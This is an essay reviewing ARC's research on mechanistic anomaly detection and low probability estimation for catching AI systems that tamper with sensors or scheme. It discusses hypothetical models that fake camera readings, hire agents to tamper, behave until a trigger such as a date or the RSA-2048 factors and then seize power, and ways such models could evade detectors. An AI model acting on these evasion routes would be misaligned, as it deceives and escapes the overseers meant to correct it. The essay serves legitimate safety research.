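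Xu's toy example has two sensors and five levers, each of which costs a dollar to pull. A robber is on the way. The first three levers together build a wall that stops him, the fourth makes one sensor report a diamond, and the fifth does the same for the other. An AI that wants both sensors to report a diamond as cheaply as possible will pull the last two. If it pulls only one of these, the sensors contradict each other. If it pulls only some of the levers for the wall, the robber takes the diamond and both sensors correctly report that it is gone.

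Matolcsi describes a test for whether an AI plans to tamper with cameras. A model predicts what the cameras will show if the AI carries out its plan. Researchers then delete parts of the plan and ask for new predictions. If any partial plan leads to cameras that disagree, the AI was probably planning to tamper with them, because half-finished tampering tends to make the cameras inconsistent, while half-finished honest work usually leaves them consistent, even if they show a bad outcome.

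Matolcsi thinks this is clever and may be useful, but he doesn't see what it has to do with heuristic explanations. If the AI's plan were in English, researchers could delete half the sentences and look at the predictions. Even if the plan is in an unreadable code, they could delete pieces at random or add noise to the AI's activations. He considers such experiments very promising, but they don't require heuristic explanations. The idea seemed to him like something ARC had tacked on after noticing that its original plan fails in new situations, though he says he may have misunderstood it.

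The 2022 proposal, which predates his time at ARC, does contain a version that uses explanations. Suppose the diamond is present in half of the trusted cases, so each sensor reports a diamond half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would report one in a quarter of cases, but they both do so in half, because they respond to the same diamond. Any good explanation of the trusted cases has to include this common cause. It can leave out tampering with both sensors at once, because this almost never happened.

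In a new case, the detector looks for a part of the explanation that accounts for each sensor's report separately but not for the agreement between them. If the AI built a wall, there is no such part, because the wall explains why the diamond is safe, and the safe diamond explains both reports and their agreement. If the AI tampered with both sensors, the detector can accept a separate cause for each report and leave the agreement unexplained, so it raises the alarm. ARC said that whether this works depends on the details of its explanations, and mostly set the method aside until it had those details. So ARC had an early sketch of the link that Matolcsi found missing. Matolcsi also wonders what happens when someone deletes a background fact such as "gravity is constant" from an explanation of honest work. He has no idea whether the resulting picture would be consistent.

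The number of partial plans is another difficulty. A 40-step plan has about a trillion, and each additional step doubles the number. Matolcsi isn't very worried about this because he expects an efficient search could find the revealing ones.

Delegation is harder to deal with. If the AI plans to hire people to tamper with the cameras, or to build another AI to do it, half of its plan may not be enough to get anyone hired. The cameras then all show an empty vault, and because they agree, the test finds nothing. ARC hopes to delete parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan, since the hired people still have to interfere with each camera separately. But this works only if the explanation goes into that much detail. If it stops at "these people are competent and want the cameras to show a diamond", that single fact accounts for every camera. Filan raised the same problem about an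 AI that is good at getting what it wants. Xu replied that the explanation has to describe how each sensor was affected, but admitted that he was confused about this area. ARC would rather start with the case where the AI doesn't delegate. It argues that the hired agent must itself tamper deliberately, so a method that works on the original AI may extend to the agent.

The test can also flag an honest AI. Suppose a robber tries to steal the diamond and tamper with every camera, and the AI protects them all. With half of its actions deleted, the AI protects only half the cameras and the robber alters the rest. The cameras then disagree, which makes the AI look guilty even though it was protecting them. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution when Matolcsi wrote. He calls it "somewhat serious", though the proposal's other problems worry him more. It seems especially awkward because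 people would want such an AI to protect sensors from attackers.

### Sudden betrayal

ARC also hoped that MAD would catch a scheming model at the moment it turns on its operators. Such a model might not tamper with the cameras, so checking whether they agree would not help, and detection would depend on how the usual reason for the model's behavior is defined. Matolcsi thinks that a narrow definition will cause false alarms whenever the model meets something new. Under a broad definition, the betrayal would not look unusual, because a schemer behaves well and betrays people for the same reason, to gain the most power in the long run. Small acts of sabotage that nobody noticed during training would make detection even harder, because the trusted cases would already contain some betrayal.

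Filan put a simple version of this to Xu, in which an AI plans to behave until day 50 and then take over, but its training covers only the first 40 days. Xu answered that a good explanation has to mention the date. Anyone who examined this AI would see that it is programmed to attack on day 50 and that it never attacked in training because day 50 had not yet come. On day 50 that explanation no longer applies, so the detector raises the alarm. This is a reasonable answer to the broad half of the dilemma, because "it always seeks power" leaves out a step that the AI's good behaviour depended on. But Xu immediately pointed out that the same rule could raise a false alarm on New Year's Day 2024 if all the training took place before then.

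How much the false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alarm. The 2022 proposal suggests that for betrayal, unlike camera tampering, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation, stop the system, have people investigate and retrain the model if necessary. The proposal acknowledges that this will not be enough if a pause would itself be catastrophic or if people can't judge what the model was doing. Stopping the system would also be a poor fit for an AI like the one guarding the vault, which has to respond quickly to new threats.

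### Experiments without explanations

Other researchers have tried simpler forms of MAD that do not need ARC's explanations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks including arithmetic, the populations of cities and the sentiment of a text. They trained each model to answer correctly if the question came with a name from an "Alice" group, and to use a faulty rule of thumb if the name came from a "Bob" group.

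The detectors learned what normal activity inside the model looks like from easy Alice questions with four of the names. They then had to pick out Bob's answers from among answers to hard questions with twelve other names from each group. Earlier versions of the test used only one name for each group, so detectors could do well just by recognizing the name. Most tasks became harder with more names.

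The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random Bob case as more suspicious than a random Alice case. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. These are the average scores across detectors on four of the tasks:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

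On the last two tasks, the average detector did no better than guessing on Llama, even though Llama had learned to answer differently for Alice and Bob. The best method averaged 0.94 across all tasks on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama, but it saw the unlabelled test cases in advance. Among methods that didn't, the best averages were 0.85 and 0.76. Working without those cases is closer to catching a betrayal the first time it happens. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests.

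These results are weak evidence about whether ARC's version would work. Most of the detectors measure how far a model's activations are from their usual range, and none has an explanation of why the model gave its answer. The models were also following a faulty rule learned from examples and were not trying to deceive anyone. But the experiment does show that unusual reasons don't reliably leave an obvious statistical trace, even in small models with simple triggers.

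A newer method does much better on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model to change its behaviour. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a model's weights and watch how its errors change. If the model uses the same parts to handle a new case as it does for the trusted cases, its errors on both should rise and fall together. On image models, the method averaged 0.93 on a standard measure of defence across seven kinds of attack and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, it consistently scored at least 0.98 on the measure that Johnston and colleagues used, even when the attacker had disguised the model's activations.

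This is closer to ARC's proposal because it tests whether trusted cases can account for the new one, but it still uses a correlation where ARC wants an explanation. Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor has to sit in parts of the model that normal behaviour doesn't depend on, since otherwise it would damage normal performance and someone would notice. That argument may not apply to a schemer, which could use the same planning ability to behave well and to betray. Xu warned in 2023 that simple methods can already solve many of the available tests, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone is making progress on the harder problem.

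### MAD on the back burner

Xu told Filan that the most likely outcome was that "we just get nothing", though he thought that if MAD worked at all, it would probably handle both tampering and betrayal. Three years later, ARC has not got much further. In ARC's 2026 overview, Michael Winer lists five ingredients of the current plan and marks only MAD as optional. He believes it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model gets high scores by cheating. But he "can't even begin to articulate how MAD would work", and he doesn't get the sense that anyone else at ARC can either. Nobody has turned the hope into a precise conjecture. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but ARC has mostly set MAD aside while it tries to understand why models perform well.

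Christiano has kept the underlying idea. In *Returning to ARC*, he writes that explanations should help researchers define loss functions in terms of the causes of what they observe. Developers could then reward an AI for the diamond that normally causes the picture, rather than the picture itself. He says ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently because he expects finding explanations at all to be the main bottleneck.

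In the meantime, Christiano would ask a simpler question about each incident: what is the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated it? He expects the estimate to jump when a model starts trying to take over, without anyone having to define a usual reason. This fails if the model can take over in a way that no investigation would notice. Researchers could instead ask what people would find if they shut down all the AI and investigated at the most incriminating moment. Christiano thinks a reliable answer to that question would provide most of what ARC wants, but that even this approach could fail. He says someone eventually has to work out how to refer to the causes of observations and not just the observations, which is the problem MAD was supposed to solve.

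## Estimating the chance of very rare failures

Low probability estimation (LPE), ARC's other intended use for its explanations, requires a definition of catastrophe but not of the usual reason for a behaviour. In Matolcsi's version, researchers have an AI agent and a slow but reliable catastrophe detector, and can run the two together on only 10,000 inputs. They have a 90% chance of seeing no failures if the agent's true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and will almost certainly see none if it is 1 in a trillion. The test results therefore hardly help them tell the two rates apart, although over a billion requests the first rate means about 10,000 catastrophes and the second probably means none.

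LPE is supposed to estimate the chance of a very rare failure by analysing the model. It could expose scheming models or, more mundanely, estimate how often a chatbot will turn hostile, as Microsoft's "Sydney" did in 2023. Matolcsi notes that very rare outbursts are usually tolerable, but might not be if the AI runs critical infrastructure or an autonomous military unit.

### Three properties of a prompt

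One of ARC's main ideas for low probability estimation (LPE) is to break a rare event into several less rare events that must happen together, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the probabilities if the events are independent. Matolcsi imagines an AI that acts catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together with probability (2/10,000)³, or 8 in a trillion. If they always occur together, the probability is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times larger.

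The sample would reveal such a complete overlap, but could easily miss a weaker one. If 1 prompt in 100,000 had all three properties, there would be a 90% chance that none of the 10,000 sampled prompts would, and the true risk would be more than a million times the estimate.

The correlation between untruth and unkindness is a fact about the people who write prompts, and the model's weights need not contain it. ARC replies that the explanation should include the correlation if the weights do represent it, and that otherwise it is enough to know the probability as well as the model "knows" it, since nobody can hope for better. Matolcsi finds this reasonable, but he thinks it rules out most of the mundane uses, because a model usually has no information about how often people will provoke it.

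Matolcsi also never worked out what "knows" means here, though he tried for a year. On one reading, a model "knows" the probabilities built into whatever makes it perform well, but not those that arise by chance. People at ARC sometimes spoke of what "SGD [stochastic gradient descent] knows". Right after giving the definition in his post, Matolcsi admits that he is only repeating half-remembered words.

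The other reading is clearer. A scheming model that plans to attack on a certain signal has some estimate, explicit or not, of how likely the signal is to appear, and extracting that estimate would be very useful. But Matolcsi thinks this is the same problem as extracting any other belief the model hides, such as the colour of a ball. That problem is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which LPE was meant to help solve. The estimate is in the model's activations when it makes its plan, so he doesn't see why researchers would need to track probabilities through a whole distribution of inputs.

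### Lowering the estimate in training

LPE could still be useful if its estimates were not realistic probabilities. In ordinary adversarial training, an attacker searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, and developers train the model on them. This stops working once such inputs are too hard to find. With LPE, the attacker would instead search for a distribution of inputs on which the estimated chance of catastrophe is fairly high, without having to find a specific input that causes one. Developers would then train the model to lower the estimate.

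Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model would notice other details that don't fit, such as the name of the president. If they randomise the name and other such details, some combination may convince the model. Suppose three neurons each check one detail and the model acts against its operators when all three fire. An estimator could find this structure without information about what makes any of the neurons fire.

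Matolcsi thinks the general idea is promising and expects that research with much simpler tools could be fairly useful. He is more worried about ARC's ambitious version. It is hard to describe a complex distribution in which every sample is realistic, and even harder to predict that the model might misbehave somewhere in it when nobody can point to an instance. Hilton's approach eases the first difficulty, since only some of the samples have to be convincing. But as testers randomise more details, that share shrinks, and so does the probability that the estimator has to detect.

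Training also tends to exploit errors in whatever it optimises. If the estimator fails to account for some way the model could cause a catastrophe, training can lower the estimate without making the model safer.

A scheming model could also choose a signal that is almost impossible to include in any distribution. Christiano's old example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. The model behaves well until it sees the factors, then launches a coup. It can check the factors with a single multiplication. If a distribution fills in random numbers of the right length, the chance that they are the correct factors is less than one in 10³⁰⁰. Even a perfect estimate of the risk would therefore be negligible, and the training signal would be "lost in the noise".

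ARC acknowledges this problem. It expected that it would have to either use a more sophisticated kind of LPE or rely entirely on MAD, but Matolcsi knew of no concrete proposal. In his reply to the posts, Hilton listed small estimates getting lost in the noise among the objections that concern him most.

Hilton's talk later that year gives a partial answer. Researchers might define a distribution by a condition even if they can't produce inputs that meet it. His example is the set of inputs that a hash function, a scrambling procedure that is easy to run and very hard to reverse, turns into a long string of zeros. An estimator might still be able to reason about these inputs. The same approach could cover prompts that contain the factors of RSA-2048, and the signal would no longer be rare within that distribution. But the attacker would still have to think of the right condition among the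 endless ones a schemer could choose.

### Ten random words

Matolcsi's biggest worry is that LPE may not work at all. As a test, he imagines prompting ChatGPT with ten words picked at random from an English dictionary. He asks how likely it is to write at least 100 words and end with "I want to kill you".

Matolcsi thinks a reliable estimate is clearly impossible. A story could drift towards that ending within 100 words in very many unlikely ways, and he cannot see how anyone would add up their probabilities. If ChatGPT can also search the web, the answer depends on what it finds, and the estimator again has to take facts about the world as given.

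ARC usually replies that the estimate only has to be as good as the model's own, which again raises the question of what the model "knows". Hilton accepts that a practical method would have to handle long outputs and models that run code, and agrees that this "sounds kind of scarily ambitious".

### The first experiments

The experiments so far involve much simpler questions. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, Wu and Hilton (2024) used three small language models with one, two and four layers. They asked how often a model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) would be one particular token, given random inputs of a certain kind. The eight kinds of input included strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and jumbles of Spanish, and each token was random and independent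 of the others.

The researchers ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input to find the true probabilities. They chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use about 65,536 runs, which is too few for random sampling to be useful.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a different distribution, in which the target token is more common, and weight each input to correct for the change. If an input is 1,000 times more likely under the new distribution than under the original, each appearance counts for a thousandth. One method adjusts the probability of each input token separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that jointly affect the output.

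The method inspired by ARC's ideas starts from the model's activations just before the output. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent, so any first part can be paired with any second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and a sorting trick avoids having to check each one. A simpler baseline fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

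Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too low scores 6.7, and one that is ten times too high scores 1.4. These are the averages over the eight kinds of input, where lower is better:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
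| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations (ARC's idea) | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

ARC's idea beat guessing but lost to both kinds of importance sampling at every size. A larger budget helped it up to a point, but not enough to match importance sampling. Wu and Hilton concluded that the two parts are not really independent.

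Matolcsi, who contributed to the theory behind the study, likes the paper but insists that it reports a negative result for ARC's methods. He adds that the experiment is early and inconclusive. The only other result on LPE at the time was a theorem about a toy setting, and Matolcsi had done most of the work on it. He thought its discussion section should make readers very sceptical that the theorem would ever apply to anything real.

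Importance sampling only works, however, if it can find inputs that produce the rare output. It fails on a model that computes the hash function SHA-256, because nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output. Yet the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random, which gives one in 2²⁵⁶. A schemer's signal could be just as hard to find, so ARC remained interested in methods that don't need to find it.

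A follow-up by Parulekar and Liu (2026), *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, makes the ranking less clear. They point out that importance sampling often finds no examples of the rarest outputs and returns zero. The 2024 scoring formula cannot handle zeros, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu use a score that allows zeros and lets researchers choose how heavily to penalise underestimates.

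Their own method splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If a tenth are kept in each of nine rounds, the estimated probability is one in a billion. When estimates that are too high and too low are penalized about equally, this method beats the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly matches it on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized much more heavily, ARC's recombination method can do better, because its estimates tend to be too high. These results are encouraging for methods that use the model's internals, but the new method still relies on sampling, which ARC wants to avoid.

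### The matching sampling principle

After the 2024 study, ARC went back to simpler networks and set a more definite goal. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that one can estimate a computation's average behaviour by analysing its structure at least as efficiently as by running it on random inputs.

ARC gives the example of a circuit that takes 100 bits as input and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, where a crude argument gives an estimate of 50%. About 10,000 random runs would reveal the difference. If the difference is too large to be due to chance, there must be a reason for it. Perhaps only the first ten bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of the 1,024 ways to set them. An estimator that uses this fact needs to check only those 1,024 cases.

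The formal version concerns a network with weights θ that receives a question c and a random input x. For every network design there should be an estimator, and for every θ an explanation π at most about as long as θ. The estimator should use π to estimate the network's average output over x. It can take as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its squared error, averaged over random questions, can be at most ε² times the variance of the output. Sampling achieves this error with the same number of runs. The question c is included because π could otherwise just contain the answer. A more practical version also requires an algorithm that finds π in about the time it takes to train the network.

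The estimate must also be "mechanistic", a word that ARC has not formally defined. ARC's overview says that a mechanistic estimate never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose a crude argument predicts that a network outputs 0 on average, but it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that someone tries. Sampling would give an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those 100 inputs but still assume an average of 0 for the rest until given a reason to do otherwise. This matters because a scheming model also behaves well on every input that anyone tries.

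Matching the accuracy of random sampling would not be enough for low probability estimation (LPE). If an event is rarer than one in N, always answering "zero" gives a smaller average squared error than estimating its probability from N random runs. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones.

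### Random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues made the clearest progress so far in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026). (This is Wilson Wu, not Gabriel Wu, who did the 2024 study.) They study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are among the simplest kinds of neural network. Each layer multiplies a list of n numbers by a grid of weights and applies a simple function to each result, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights are random, and the inputs are independent draws from a bell curve. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network from its weights.

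The method never runs an input through the network. Instead, it calculates how the activations are distributed at each layer:

1. It describes the distribution by its cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher-order ones measure departures from a bell curve.
2. At the input, the variances are 1 and all the other cumulants are 0.
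3. When a layer multiplies by its weights, an algebraic rule gives the new cumulants.
4. When the layer applies its simple function, the method replaces the function with a series of polynomials, keeps the first few terms, and calculates the new cumulants from those.
5. After the last layer, the first-order cumulants are the estimate.

Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the network's width n grows. Random sampling needs about 1/ε² runs, at roughly n² operations each, to reach a typical error of ε, so its running time is of order n²/ε². The basic version of ARC's method only matches this running time. Storing the higher-order cumulants more compactly reduces it to order n/ε², so the advantage over sampling grows with the width. The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial functions, and it requires ε²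 to shrink at least as fast as 1/n².

In experiments with a width of 256 and four hidden layers, the method beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. With two hidden layers, the factor was around 1,000. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error grows in proportion to the number of layers raised to the power K, so with K = 3, doubling the number of layers could multiply the error by eight. They measure computation by counting arithmetic operations, but minor operations that barely affect this count take up most of their current code's running time.

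For rare events, they changed the last function to output 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. Using as much computation as 5,695 random runs, the method had a relative error below 30% for probabilities around 1 in 570,000. It continued to beat every alternative they tried, including always guessing zero, for probabilities down to nearly 1 in 57 million.

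This weakens one of Matolcsi's complaints. In 2025 the only method based on ARC's ideas had performed worse than its main rival, and now a method based on those ideas can estimate probabilities far below the reach of sampling without a single example of the event. But in a random network, many small influences add up to push a value above the threshold of 3, which is why a description close to a bell curve works so well. This is not much like a hidden trigger, which is a structure that training builds into a network and that random weights lack. The method cannot yet take such structure into account.

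Wu and colleagues also tried training on the estimate. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by lowering the calculated error instead of the error measured on samples. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the network stops being random as it learns. They suggest separating the weights into a structured part and a random part, but leave this for future work.

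The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is also offering outsiders at least $100,000 in prizes for improving the method's estimates on random networks (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, says the ultimate goal is methods that work on trained networks. Handling the ten-word question is much further off, because it involves a large trained model that produces its answer over a hundred or more steps.

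### Real prompts

Even a method for trained networks would require information about which inputs are likely. In ARC's overview, Winer notes that analyzing a model cannot reveal how often people ask it for homework help rather than relationship advice, so ARC plans to learn about the inputs from samples.

This could work very well if the general form of the distribution is known. Suppose again that it is a bell curve with a known width (standard deviation) and an unknown centre, and that the model fails on any input more than six widths above the centre, which happens about once in a billion draws. From 10,000 samples, researchers could typically locate the centre to within a hundredth of a width, and so estimate the failure rate to within about 6%, even though they would almost certainly have seen no failures.

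That accuracy comes entirely from knowing the shape of the curve, and nobody knows the equivalent for the untrue, unnecessary and unkind prompts. Winer suggests assuming that the inputs come from a generative network with unknown weights, which would be flexible enough to represent correlations between such properties. But if none of the sampled prompts has all three properties, the network's estimate of how often they coincide will depend on how it generalises from those samples.
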